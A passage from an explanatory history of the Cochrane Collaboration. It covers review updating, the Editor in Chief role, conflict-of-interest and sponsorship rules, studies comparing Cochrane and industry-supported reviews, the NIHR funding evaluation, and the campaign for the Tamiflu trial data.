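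Authors updated most of their early reviews. French and colleagues compared the reviews of 1998 with the versions available four years later and found that authors had updated 254 of the 362 that remained, or 70%, including those for which they had searched again and found no new trials. Updating later became less common. In Tricco's sample, authors had updated only 100 of the 301 published reviews by 2008. Li and colleagues found that 64% of the reviews in the Library between 2003 and 2024 had never been updated, and that the typical gap between updates was nearly five years. Some of the reviews without updates were new, and others covered questions on which nobody had run another trial.

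How much harm this did depends on how often an update changes a review's conclusions. French and colleagues found changed conclusions in only 23 of their 254 updated reviews, or 9%, and argued that Cochrane should drop the fixed two-year rule and update the reviews that most needed it. This was reasonable, because checking every review every two years uses up time that authors could spend on new questions. However, they could not know whether updating the 108 reviews that nobody had updated would have changed their conclusions. The figure also varies a lot. *The Cochrane Collaboration*, an article on musculoskeletal medicine, reports that 36 of the 52 updated reviews in one 2008 issue had changed conclusions. By then authors may have been updating mainly when they knew that something had changed.

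Readers often couldn't tell whether an old review addressed a settled question or a neglected one. French and colleagues cite a check of 1,268 reviews in early 2002, which found that 68% gave no date for the latest new studies or for any change to the conclusions.

### An Editor in Chief

Tricco and colleagues pointed out that the Library was unusual in having no single person responsible for its quality. Each group answered for its own reviews, and if two groups had different standards, nobody had the job of choosing between them. This helped the Library stay independent, since a company or minister who wanted to influence all of it would have had to deal with some 50 editors in different institutions. But it also meant that a weak group could continue without improving.

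In 2008 Cochrane appointed its first Editor in Chief, David Tovey, who served from 2009 to 2019, according to Cochrane's *Dr. David Tovey awarded Emeritus Editor-in-Chief*. Cochrane also formed an editorial board made up of the coordinating editors of all the Review Groups. Starr and colleagues expected these changes to make editing more consistent. Income from national licences paid for a central editorial unit, so for the first time some editors didn't depend on a group's grants.

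The Steering Group decided at the same time to create a committee to protect the new editor. Smith, Tovey and colleagues (2011), in *The cochrane library oversight committee*, trace the idea to 1999, when George Lundberg was very publicly fired as editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Cochrane's committee was meant to prevent or settle disputes over the Library's content between the Editor in Chief and the Steering Group, the Review Groups or the publisher. This was a sensible precaution, because with one person in charge of the Library, anyone who disliked a review knew whom to pressure.

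The Editor in Chief did not take over the groups, which kept their own staff and budgets, but the centre could set common standards. By 2013 Cochrane had 80 standards for conducting a review and 108 for reporting one. Oxman, who wanted better reviews, warned that many authors and editorial teams were already overwhelmed and said Cochrane should introduce improvements gradually.

Tricco and colleagues had hoped the new editor would substantially reduce the number of unfinished reviews. Runjic and colleagues tracked protocols from 2010, Tovey's second year in the post. Authors finished slightly fewer of these than of the protocols from a decade earlier, and took longer to do so. The two studies can't show whether the results would have been worse without an Editor in Chief. The most common reason authors gave for abandoning a protocol was lack of time, which a central editor could do little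 about.

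## 2003 to 2025: the rules against commercial sponsorship

Cochrane was a network that could not pay its authors, so money from drug companies was attractive. In 2003 it came out that a company had helped to pay for a Cochrane review while having a stake in the result. Cochrane adopted its first policy on commercial sponsorship that year, but several contributors wrote to the Steering Group asking for a stricter one. In October, a week before Cochrane's annual meeting in Barcelona, Moynihan (2003) asked in *Cochrane at crossroads over drug company sponsorship* whether vested interests could sponsor independent evaluation, and thought the decision on sponsorship could greatly affect Cochrane's future.

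The meeting reached no decision. Cochrane then consulted its contributors, received 156 responses, and in April 2004 banned companies from sponsoring reviews. It also limited or prohibited their sponsorship of its groups and activities, according to the version history in Macbeth, Webster and colleagues (2020), *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*. It amended the policy a year later, after more discussion at its annual meetings.

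There were reasonable arguments for taking the money. Mike Clarke had estimated that Cochrane needed at least 10,000 more reviews, and companies could have paid for many of them. Companies also held unpublished trial results that independent reviewers often couldn't get. A published protocol leaves a sponsor less room to interfere, and if the authors declare who paid, readers can take that into account.

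But a protocol doesn't set the wording of a review's conclusions, which are the part most doctors read. A sponsor can also choose which reviews to pay for, and a company has an incentive to pay for reviews of drugs whose trials went well. The Library could therefore cover those drugs disproportionately even if every sponsored review were honest. In 2003 there was little evidence beyond anecdotes of how much sponsors changed the reviews they paid for.

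### The same drugs, reviewed twice

Peter Gøtzsche, one of Cochrane's founders, set out to measure the effect with two colleagues, Jørgensen and Hilden. They published *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) in 2006. They started from the 1,596 reviews in the first Cochrane Library issue of 2003, the one with the toothbrush review. Of these, 175 used meta-analysis to compare two drugs. For each, the team looked for a meta-analysis in an ordinary journal that covered the same drugs and the same disease, shared no authors with the Cochrane review, and had appeared within two years of it.

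They found 24 pairs. Drug companies had supported eight of the journal reviews by providing grants, authors or major help such as statistical analysis. The team recorded whether each review recommended the newer drug without reservations.

| Support for the journal review | Pairs | Journal reviews with an unreserved recommendation | Cochrane reviews with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | 8 | 7 | 0 |
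| Not declared | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-profit or none | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The eighth company-supported review reached no conclusion, and the other seven all favoured the new drug. If company support made no difference, each of those seven disagreements would have been equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all seven going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016.

The bottom two rows of the table show that journal reviews without declared company support were about as cautious as Cochrane's. This suggests that the enthusiasm was linked to company support rather than to publication in a journal.

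On average, the two sides had estimated similar treatment effects and differed mostly in how they interpreted them. Two reviews of enoxaparin, a drug to prevent blood clots, used the same two trials, with 7,081 patients. The Cochrane authors noted that the older drug was cheaper and asked for trials with longer follow-up. The company-supported authors cited an economic study that found enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care. In another pair of reviews, on the schizophrenia drug amisulpride, both teams saw signs that unfavourable trials might be missing. The company-supported team dismissed the problem because the manufacturer had told them there were no other studies.

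The similarity holds only on average, though. Individual pairs differed by more than chance would explain, partly because the teams had included different trials. In the reviews of the antidepressant paroxetine, the company-supported team left out 12 trials that met its own criteria.

The conclusions also differed partly because of a disagreement about what a review is for. Seven of the eight Cochrane teams objected to the new drug's price, and none of the company-supported teams did. Someone who thinks health services, not reviewers, should consider price would see less bias here. But six of the Cochrane teams also had doubts about the trials themselves or their findings.

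Jørgensen and colleagues scored the quality of each review from 0 to 7, and the median was 7 for Cochrane and 3 for the journals. This result deserves less weight because the three researchers were affiliated with a Cochrane centre and knew which reviews were Cochrane's. Andy Oxman had also helped to develop both the scale and the handbook that Cochrane authors follow, so Cochrane reviews were likely to score well.

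All the Cochrane reviews in the study were published before the 2004 ban, so the study can't show whether the ban improved anything. It is better evidence that company support is associated with more favorable conclusions, though that evidence comes from only eight pairs.

Research on trials has found a similar pattern. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a survey in which trials with for-profit funders were five times as likely to recommend the experimental drug as the drug of choice, even after adjustment for the size of the effect. In another survey, none of 56 manufacturer-supported trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers had results unfavourable to the manufacturer. In *Cochrane announces a new, more rigorous “conflict of interest” policy*, Soares-Weiser cites a Cochrane review, updated in 2017, which found that company-sponsored studies disproportionately favour the sponsor's products. She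 adds that sponsors can influence the wording of the question, the design and conduct of the study, or the decision to publish.

### From sponsors to authors

The 2004 ban mainly kept funding independent. In March 2014 Cochrane adopted new rules to keep authorship independent, set out in *Commercial Sponsorship Policy* (Farquhar, Hill and colleagues, 2014). Company employees and people with relevant patents could not be authors. People with weaker ties, such as consultancies, could join a team if the first author and more than half of the authors had no such ties.

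*Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy* (Tovey, Macbeth and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a compromise. Some people had wanted to exclude everyone with a competing interest. Others argued that this would make it too hard to recruit good researchers in some fields, and that governments in many countries were encouraging researchers to work with industry.

By late 2018 Cochrane was reviewing the compromise. Gøtzsche, whom the board had just expelled, was accusing Cochrane of growing friendly to industry, and some people on social media predicted that it would relax the rules. Tovey and colleagues called this "entirely unfounded and untrue" and said the only question was how much stricter the rules should get.

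Cochrane ran an open online survey that drew nearly 1,000 responses, compared the policies of 33 other organisations and interviewed 16 people. Its project team then sent the Governing Board a paper with recommendations in October 2019. The board accepted them and approved the new policy in February 2020, which took effect that October.

| | 2014 policy | 2020 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who must be free of relevant financial conflicts | The first author and more than half the team | The first and last authors and at least two-thirds of the team |
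| Recent employees of a company with a stake, and patent holders | Barred | Barred, as are owners of such a company |
| Researchers on trials that a company controlled | Could lead the review and counted as free of conflict | Can't be first or last author, and count as conflicted |
| Editors | Could not handle reviews related to their conflicts | Must have no relevant financial conflicts |

The last author is often the most senior member of the team and could influence a review without being listed first. A clear majority of survey respondents wanted the same rule for first and last authors.

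The two-thirds rule was more contentious. The project team admitted that the earlier threshold, a simple majority, was arbitrary. Supporters of a higher threshold thought it would make the reviews more trustworthy and the policy clearer, while opponents worried about the extra work for Review Groups. Cochrane tightened the rule even though the project's own board never agreed and 76% of survey respondents thought the old rule was either acceptable or already too strict.

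In practice, the higher fraction changes less than one might expect. In a team of $n$ authors, the old rule allowed fewer than $n/2$ to have a conflict and the new rule allows at most $n/3$:

| Authors in the team | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most with a conflict, 2014 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Most with a conflict, 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For a team of three authors, the typical size in the study by Tricco and colleagues, the limit is one person under either policy, but that person must now be the middle author. The main changes for small teams are the rules about the last author and about company trials.

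### The rules in force

Cochrane reorganised its policies in June 2025 without changing the rules for authors. One policy now covers everyone involved in publishing reviews, and another covers the groups and boards.

No company with a financial interest in a review's topic may fund or produce the review. Governments, universities and charities may fund one, but they cannot interfere with its design, conduct or publication. Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025) sets a broader rule for groups, which cannot take money from any commercial source with an interest in the topics that the Library covers. Since the Library covers health care in general, this excludes almost every health company. A bank, for example, would have been an acceptable donor under the 2014 definitions.

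Nobody who works for a drug or medical device company can be a member of Cochrane, sit on its boards or hold a core role in one of its groups. Members of the Governing Board must declare any financial interest in Cochrane's work from the past ten years.

An author's financial interest is relevant if the money comes from a company that makes, develops or distributes a treatment in the review, or a treatment that it could be compared with. There is no minimum amount, and the reason for the payment doesn't matter. For example, a cardiologist who gave one paid talk about a company's migraine drug two years ago has a relevant conflict if she joins a review of the same company's heart drug. Consultancy fees, shares, research funding, royalties and travel expenses also count. Cochrane considered setting a threshold, as some research funders do, but decided that it would be hard to do fairly across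 countries and medical specialties.

Money that a company pays to an author's employer counts as a conflict only if the author can access or control it. The author must declare it either way.

The rules look back 36 months from the day the authors register the title, and they apply until publication. For an update, the 36 months are counted back from the decision to start work. An author with a permissible conflict can be on the original team, but anyone who joins after the protocol is published must have had no conflicts for the previous 36 months. A consultant can therefore stop taking fees, wait three years and lead a review, even though their opinions about the drug may not have changed much.

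People who have worked on a trial may not judge it. This applies to independent trials as well as company ones. They cannot:

- set the criteria for which studies the review includes
- decide whether their own trial meets those criteria
- extract data from their trial or assess its risk of bias
- rate the certainty of its evidence with GRADE

They also cannot be first or last author of the review if a company decided at least part of the trial's design and controlled the analysis and reporting. In that case, they count towards the third of the team that is allowed to have conflicts of interest. They may lead the review if the company only provided money or supplies and independent researchers kept complete control of the trial.

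This exception fits awkwardly with the rule that research funding from a company with a stake disqualifies a first or last author. Someone who ran a company-funded trial independently would seem to be eligible under the exception but ineligible under that rule, unless the money went to an employer and the researcher had no control over it. Cochrane acknowledged in 2025 that some of its wording had been ambiguous, and said the new versions clarified it.

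### Beliefs, careers and private practice

Authors must also declare non-financial interests, such as published opinions about the treatment or membership of an organisation with a political position on it. These declarations never stop anyone from taking part.

Cochrane had also considered barring authors over non-financial interests. In 2018 Tovey and colleagues wrote that such interests had made it hard for some teams they knew of to approach a question neutrally, with "the potential for 'spin' or worse" in the resulting reviews. They thought some exclusions might be necessary. A year later Soares-Weiser, by then Editor in Chief, said there would be none, because there was no empirical evidence that such interests affect research results and because people could make unfair accusations about them. In the survey, 52% of respondents wanted authors to declare earlier reviews and public opinions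 on the treatment, but 68% did not want these to bar anyone.

Her first reason is weaker than her second, because a lack of evidence may only mean that few people have looked, and Cochrane's own editors had described cases. But everyone who knows a subject has opinions about it, and people could easily use a rule against opinions to exclude reviewers with unpopular ones. The ban on judging one's own trial also covers one of the worst cases, since researchers may care as much about their trial's reputation as about a fee.

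The 2020 policy's treatment of private practice is harder to defend. A surgeon who charges for each operation can make far more from a favourable review than a speaker gets for one talk. The surgeon must declare income from private practice, but it doesn't normally prevent authorship. Editors are expected to refer the case if one treatment brings in a significant share of that income.

### Checking the declarations

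The rules depend on authors telling the truth and on someone checking. Until recently, Review Groups did the checking. Tovey and colleagues reported that an audit had found some groups applying the 2014 rules less rigorously than others. The declarations in published reviews also sometimes differed significantly from those in Cochrane's internal system.

The ban on company funding has been easier to enforce. *Epidemiology and Reporting Characteristics of Systematic Reviews of Biomedical Research* covered 300 systematic reviews from many journals. None of the 45 Cochrane reviews reported for-profit funding, and only two did not report how they were funded. Among 119 non-Cochrane reviews of treatments, four reported full or partial for-profit funding, but 53 gave no information about funding.

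The 2020 policy gave Review Groups less discretion. They could not register a title until the team met the rules, and after work began, they generally could not fix a breach by changing the authors. Cochrane can withdraw a published review that breaks the rules, and it treats deliberate concealment as scientific misconduct. It also promised a full audit every three years.

An independent panel advises on difficult cases. It used to report to the Governing Board, but since 2020 it has reported to the Editor in Chief, who also decides the most serious appeals. The project team argued that conflicts of interest were part of editorial quality and that the board should concentrate on strategy. The change puts a lot of trust in one person. If an Editor in Chief were too lenient with a prominent author, the panel would be taking its complaint to the same person who had made the decision.

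The stricter rules did not cover every new submission until about six years after the board's decision in 2019. Reviews that had begun before October 2020 could stay under the 2014 rules until October 1, 2025, when Cochrane retired those rules. Editors who already had financial conflicts in 2020 also had five years to give them up, but in the meantime they could not approve reviews related to those conflicts.

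In 2025, Cochrane also simplified how authors declare their interests. Authors had complained about the outside website used for this, and they now send a Word form with each manuscript. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal once.

### The experts left out

In some small specialties, most of the people who know a treatment well have worked with the company that makes it. Strict rules keep many of them from leading a review, and people with a direct financial interest cannot referee one either. Tovey and colleagues acknowledged that a team of professional reviewers with no specialist knowledge might miss important clinical implications.

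Cochrane's answer is that a specialist with consultancy income can still join the remaining third of the team as a middle author and explain to the others how doctors use the drug. The project team argued that any loss of expertise had to be weighed against the gain in reputation. Neither side had measured how many specialists the rules turned away, or whether reviews without them were worse. The board said it aspired to go further and make the reviews completely free of commercial influence as soon as possible.

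### Clean reviewers, company trials

Even a review team with no conflicts of interest has to rely on existing trials, which manufacturers may have funded. In October 2025 Cochrane published three reviews of GLP-1 drugs, a group of medicines used to treat obesity. The World Health Organization had commissioned them for its guidelines, according to Cochrane's *GLP-1 drugs effective for weight loss, but more independent studies needed*. Tirzepatide's manufacturer had funded every study in the review by Franco, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Tirzepatide for adults living with obesity*. Liraglutide's manufacturer had funded 22 of the studies in Meza, Bracchiglione and colleagues (2025), *Liraglutide for adults living with obesity*. Both teams warned readers about this funding and called for independent studies.

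A warning is useful, but it doesn't improve the evidence. If a manufacturer has compared its drug with a placebo and never with a rival's drug, reviewers can't tell from its trials which drug is better. Warnings also used to be rare. In the sample of 300 reviews, only 13 of the 42 Cochrane reviews to which the question applied reported who had funded the included trials or what conflicts of interest the trial authors had, though this was far better than the 7 of 118 among other reviews of treatments.

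The 2006 comparison shows that independent reviewers can have less access to data than company-supported ones. Two teams reviewed fluticasone, an inhaled asthma drug. The company-supported team had data on individual patients. The Cochrane team asked trial authors for more data, but every request failed. Of the two paroxetine reviews, only the company-supported one included 20 trials that it cited as "data on file". Cochrane later spent years trying to get withheld data on the influenza drug Tamiflu.

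### Money from foundations

Cochrane's rules bar a company with a stake from giving a Review Group any money but allow a foundation to give millions. In September 2016 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation committed $1,156,829 to Cochrane over ten months, according to the foundation's grant record. Cochrane said the money would support new technology for handling health data, including machine learning, with a focus on mothers and children.

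Some vaccine opponents saw the grant as a bribe. Frompovich (2019) brought it up in *Is There A “Cui Bono” Already Accruing From The Gates $1.15 Million* while attacking Cochrane's work on vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. She cited a headline accusing the foundation of buying Cochrane's integrity. It is fair to ask who benefits, but the question isn't evidence that anyone changed a review. The stated purpose of the grant was to develop technology.

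The Gates Foundation spends heavily on vaccines, which Cochrane reviews, and has strong public views about them. The more serious worry is that a grantee hoping for another million dollars has a reason to avoid offending the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything.

The 2020 policy addresses this only loosely. Macbeth and colleagues describe a charity or foundation that funds a review of a treatment on which it has a "well-documented position", and warn that it may try to influence the conclusions. They say no specific rule is possible, so editors should raise the matter with the review's authors and, if there seems to be a risk of undue influence, take it to the conflict of interest panel and the Editor in Chief. A charity loses its special treatment only if a company provides all its money and controls it. The policy's example is the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the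 tobacco company Philip Morris International set up.

A donor can also have an interest in accurate reviews. Open Philanthropy describes a three-year, $300,000 grant from Good Ventures, a foundation that works with the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell uses Cochrane reviews to decide which charities to recommend, and Good Ventures gave the money mainly as "good citizenship", in recognition of that use. If a review were wrong, GiveWell could direct donors' money to a programme that doesn't work.

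## 2004 to 2017: the quality and use of the reviews, and the struggle for the Tamiflu data

Cochrane's founders had promised that its reviews would be more reliable than those in ordinary journals and that doctors and governments would use them. Many of the researchers who checked whether Cochrane had kept these promises worked with it, because few other people knew how to judge a systematic review.

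### Errors in Cochrane's own reviews

*Quality of Cochrane reviews* (Olsen, Middleton and colleagues, 2001) reports an early check by ten methodologists affiliated with Cochrane. They assessed 52 reviews that first appeared in the last Library issue of 1998 and found major problems in 15. In nine of these, the evidence did not fully support the conclusion, and all nine made the new treatment look better than it was. Authors' enthusiasm for the treatments they had chosen to review is one possible explanation.

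The 29% figure is rough. The assessors spent at most ten hours on the exercise and had no checklist, and when two of them read the same review, they agreed completely only a third of the time. Four reviews were full of spelling and typing errors, and all four also had problems with their methods and conclusions, so any reader can treat such errors as a warning sign.

Cochrane responded with better advice on writing conclusions, more training and, eventually, central checks. Between September 2013 and September 2015 its central editors screened 398 reviews that NIHR-funded groups had already approved. Kleijnen, Alderson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Evaluation of NIHR investment in Cochrane infrastructure and systematic reviews* that only 20 needed major changes, 277 minor ones and 101 almost none. They wondered whether changes that took up to seven pages to describe were really minor.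 This check and the earlier one used different standards, so their results can't show that the share of seriously flawed reviews fell from 29% to 5%.

Some weaknesses persisted. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* compared review authors' ratings of how trials had assigned patients with the instructions in Cochrane's handbook. The ratings often didn't follow the instructions, though some authors may have known more about a trial than they wrote down. *Does updating improve the methodological and reporting quality of systematic reviews?* compared 53 Cochrane reviews before and after an update and found that their reporting improved slightly but their design and conduct did not.

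### Better than journal reviews, on average

Most comparisons of review quality favoured Cochrane, but not all did. *A comparison of the quality of Cochrane reviews and systematic reviews* (2002) applied two quality scales and found that Cochrane reviews reported some items better and journal reviews reported others better. Overall quality was low. The 2006 comparison of matched drug reviews by Jørgensen and colleagues gave the clearest result in Cochrane's favour. The same team's later study, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, did not match the meta-analyses by drug. It found that 40% of the company-supported meta-analyses recommended the new drug without reservation, against 22% of the independent ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. The independent meta-analyses were still of higher quality, partly because they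 included most of the ten Cochrane reviews in the sample.

*Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic*, by Useem and colleagues, compared a larger set of reviews, 40 matched pairs on heart disease that covered the same treatments and outcomes. According to a summary by Kleijnen and colleagues, the non-Cochrane reviews reported larger effects with less precision, and 37.5% of the pairs had discrepant results. Only 129 of the 344 trials were in both reviews of a pair. Another 111 were only in the Cochrane review and 104 only in the other one. Two careful teams can therefore get different answers simply because they include different trials. Other researchers also cited a review more often if its effect was at least twice as large as its partner's, so the more cautious review could easily get less attention.

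The figures most favourable to Cochrane come from reviews of pain and lung disease published between 2010 and 2015. Assessors rated 88% of the Cochrane reviews as having a low risk of bias, compared with 12% of the others. Kleijnen and colleagues took the ratings from a database at Kleijnen Systematic Reviews, a company that produces reviews itself and so had no obvious reason to favour a competitor. But the other reviews ranged from hurried student projects to reviews for government agencies. Kleijnen and colleagues thought reviews from the best agencies were probably as good as Cochrane's, or better.

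### Most reviews out of date

A good review still misleads if it leaves out the latest trials. Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers (2010) estimated in *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day* that researchers published about 14 trials a day in 1979, when Archie Cochrane reproached his profession, and 75 a day three decades later. They wrote that the Collaboration was keeping fewer than half of its reviews up to date. By 2012, nearly 70% of the reviews had gone at least two years without an update, according to Chandler and Hopewell.

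In 2014 the NIHR asked the groups it funded which of their reviews needed an update. They listed 1,250 out of 1,686, or 74%. The Airways group listed only 18 of its 67 reviews, while Pregnancy and Childbirth, which had grown out of the perinatal team, listed 312 of 342. These figures include updates already under way.

Popular reviews also went out of date. The most cited Cochrane review of 2014, on preventing falls in older people, had last been updated in 2012, and the next update was not due until 2017. Staff at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, had found at least 35 new trials that might belong in it.

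Chalmers and his two co-authors blamed the method as well as the shortage of people. Early Cochrane reviews were often 10 or 20 pages long, while some modern reviews were longer than the reports of all their included trials combined. They asked whether patients would be better served by elaborate reviews of a quarter of their questions or leaner reviews of most of them. Cochrane had mostly chosen reliability, even though every new standard that made a review more reliable also made it slower to produce and harder to update.

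### Who used the reviews

Guideline writers used Cochrane reviews heavily. Chandler and Hopewell note that by July 2013, 1,158 of the reviews had informed 238 guidelines and similar documents from NICE, its Scottish counterpart and the World Health Organization. This matters more than how many doctors read the reviews, because a guideline can change what thousands of doctors do.

The NIHR commissioned a separate evaluation of what its money had achieved between 2007 and 2011. *The impact of Cochrane Systematic Reviews* covers the 1,502 new and updated reviews that the 20 NIHR-funded groups produced in those years. The evaluators sent questionnaires to the groups and to first authors of 60 reviews, interviewed eight guideline developers, and searched guidelines for citations. About 480 of the reviews, roughly a third, were cited in guidance. The developers said that when a review didn't fit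 their question, they often still used its search strategy or list of trials. They also complained that reviews were out of date or too narrow.

Effects on patients were much harder to find. Of the 29 authors who replied, 83% did not know whether their review had changed anyone's behaviour. In the best example, a review of drugs that help blood to clot in injured patients led to further research, and British ambulance crews now give one of the drugs, tranexamic acid, to people who are bleeding badly. Two of the evaluators edited for one of the 20 groups, but they tried to guard against exaggeration by excluding claims that they could not find a document to support.

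Citing a Cochrane review doesn't prove that the review influenced the decision. For example, Kleijnen and colleagues could not see how the Cochrane review had made any difference to NICE's decision to recommend aflibercept, a drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes. NICE based that decision on two trials and an economic model.

### What the savings were worth

The Chief Medical Officer, the UK government's senior medical adviser, had asked for the 2017 evaluation to find out whether the NIHR should keep funding Cochrane. The NIHR was spending about £6 million a year on Cochrane's UK centre and 21 Review Groups. A team at the University of York estimated the value of four reviews that the committee considered especially influential.

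The team measured health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. It then calculated

$$\text{net value} = \lambda \times \text{QALYs gained} - \text{added cost of treatment}$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount the NHS is willing to pay for one QALY, set at £30,000. The team had almost no data on how far a review changes what doctors do, so it assumed that each review had increased the use of the treatment by 1%.

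| Subject of the review | QALYs gained | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 15,816 | £409 million |
| Preventing falls in older people | 1,558 | £48 million |
| Joint care for depression and anxiety | 416 | £6.5 million |
| Drugs for diabetic eye disease | 116 | £0.9 million |

For statins, 15,816 QALYs at £30,000 each are worth £474 million, and the extra treatment costs about £65 million. If the review had increased use by only 0.1%, it would still be worth £41 million. In theory, the benefits of this one review could cover the cost of decades of NIHR support.

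The committee did not accept that reasoning, calling a few successes a weak justification for all the other reviews, some of which had little chance of helping anyone. It also thought that £15,000 might be a better estimate of what a QALY costs the NHS elsewhere. At that price, treating one patient with the eye drug goes from a gain of £5,061 to a loss of £3,789. A sound review of an effective drug could therefore leave patients worse off overall if the NHS paid for the drug by cutting something more useful. Nobody knew whether 1% was too high or too low.

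### The NIHR's complaints

Kleijnen and colleagues concluded that Cochrane had been good value but had become slightly less so. They objected to "empty" reviews, which find no study that meets their criteria. These made up 11% of the reviews from NIHR-funded groups in 2010 and about 6% of those from other groups. An empty review can show researchers where a trial is needed, but it gives little help to someone who must decide now. One Cochrane review of vision screening found no randomised trials and concluded that there was no evidence. A European organisation then had to commission another review that included observational studies, which compare people who did and did not get a treatment, without assigning it at random.

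The committee also criticised slow editing. In more than half of Cochrane's groups, the typical review spent over a year with the editors. Money could shorten the wait, as reviews that received a special NIHR award came out up to two and a half years sooner than others. Cochrane's own editors had written that "Transparency is the best arbiter of quality", but Cochrane knew which groups performed badly and did not publish the results.

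The committee recommended that the NIHR keep funding the groups, but tie the money to performance and consider having fewer, larger groups. It wanted them to focus on questions that mattered to the NHS. This would have given the funder more influence over the topics, though not over the conclusions. The NIHR later ended the grants.

One of the ten most-read Cochrane reviews of 2014, on influenza drugs, did what the committee wanted. The NIHR had paid for it, and it addressed a question on which the government had spent hundreds of millions of pounds. Getting the evidence took more than four years.

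### A comment about Tamiflu

Tamiflu is Roche's brand name for oseltamivir, a drug that blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that helps the influenza virus spread from cell to cell. From the mid-2000s governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic. The UK spent £424 million on its Tamiflu stockpile, according to the National Audit Office, and the United States spent more than $1.3 billion on influenza antivirals. Governments wanted to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of overcrowded hospitals, and few would have paid that much just to shorten an illness by a day.

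Cochrane's 2006 review of these drugs supported that hope. Its conclusion about complications relied on a pooled analysis of ten Roche trials, which Laurent Kaiser and colleagues had published in 2003. Four of the six authors worked for Roche. The analysis reported that Tamiflu reduced chest complications requiring antibiotics from 10.3% of patients with influenza to 4.6%, and hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.7%. But only two of the ten trials had been published in full, and Cochrane's reviewers had accepted the company's summary of the other eight without being able to check them.

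Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, noticed this in July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic. He submitted a comment through Cochrane's feedback system asking how the authors could vouch for trials they had not seen. Cochrane's editors, referees and authors had all missed the problem, or had not thought it serious.

The lead author, Tom Jefferson, was already updating the review, and he and his colleagues asked Kaiser for the data. Kaiser referred them to Roche, which offered access if they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept the agreement itself secret. Jefferson refused because readers could not have checked a review based on secret data, just as they could not check Kaiser's paper.

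In December 2009 the team published an update that left out the eight trials. The risk of chest complications with oseltamivir was now 0.55 times the risk with a placebo, but the 95% interval ran from 0.22 to 1.35, so the drug might have prevented most complications or caused some. The estimate had hardly moved from Kaiser's, but Cochrane now had too little data to say that the benefit was real, which is different from finding no effect.

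### Reports by the thousand

Roche then released part of what the team had asked for. According to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, the team received about 3,200 pages on Kaiser's ten trials, which were only sections of the trials' clinical study reports. A clinical study report is the detailed account of a trial that a company prepares for regulators, with the protocol, the analysis plan and tables of results. It can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article has perhaps ten.

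Regulators were the other possible source. In 2007 Gøtzsche and Jørgensen had asked the European Medicines Agency for the trial reports on two slimming drugs, and the agency had refused in order to protect the companies' commercial interests. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who sided with them in 2010, and the agency changed its policy. In 2011, under the new policy, it sent the Tamiflu team tens of thousands of pages in response to a freedom of information request.

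Even incomplete reports showed that serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose published papers did not report any. The reviewers also learned how many trials existed, which they needed to know before they could say what was missing. They stopped using journal articles and worked from the reports. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors*, an overview of the reviews of these drugs, attributes that decision to the flaws in Kaiser's analysis.

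Getting the rest of the data took a public campaign. The *British Medical Journal* published its correspondence with Roche, and Cochrane joined AllTrials, a campaign launched in 2013 to have every clinical trial registered and its results reported. Roche had argued that regulators should judge such detailed data, but in 2013 it supplied the full reports, as did GlaxoSmithKline, which makes zanamivir, a similar inhaled drug.

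### The answer in 2014

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, used the reports of 46 trials, 20 of them on oseltamivir. The change from the analysis behind the 2006 review was large:

| Outcome with oseltamivir | Kaiser's analysis (2003) | Cochrane review (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 1.7% reduced to 0.7% | No clear difference |
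| Chest complications | 10.3% reduced to 4.6% | Pneumonia 1 percentage point lower, but unconfirmed |

The full reports contained details about the pneumonia result that a reader could not have learned from the published figures. No trial had defined pneumonia. In most trials, doctors recorded what they thought or what patients told them, and none of the treatment trials reported pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. The five trials that used a more detailed form for diagnosing pneumonia showed no significant benefit.

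Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. Taken as a preventive, it reduced the share of people who developed influenza with symptoms by about 3 percentage points. It also caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in one in 22. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support stockpiling.

The US regulator had said something similar for years on Tamiflu's American label, which stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Governments could have read this before they bought the drug, so secrecy explains only part of the spending.

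### The objections

Roche rejected the overall conclusion (Arastoo and Khorram Khorshid, 2014, *Do we need a replacement medication for influenza with good efficacy?*). Other influenza researchers had three main objections.

The Tamiflu trials had mostly enrolled fairly healthy people, few of whom would have needed a hospital, so they could not show whether the drug saves lives among the very ill. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, from the European disease control agency, therefore relied largely on observational studies. In one analysis of hospital patients during the 2009 pandemic, the odds of death were 19% lower among those who received these drugs (confidence interval 7% to 30%). Roche had funded that study. The larger problem is that doctors chose whom to treat, and patients who died quickly had less time to receive a drug. The researchers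 adjusted for the timing of treatment, but adjustment cannot remove bias as reliably as random assignment.

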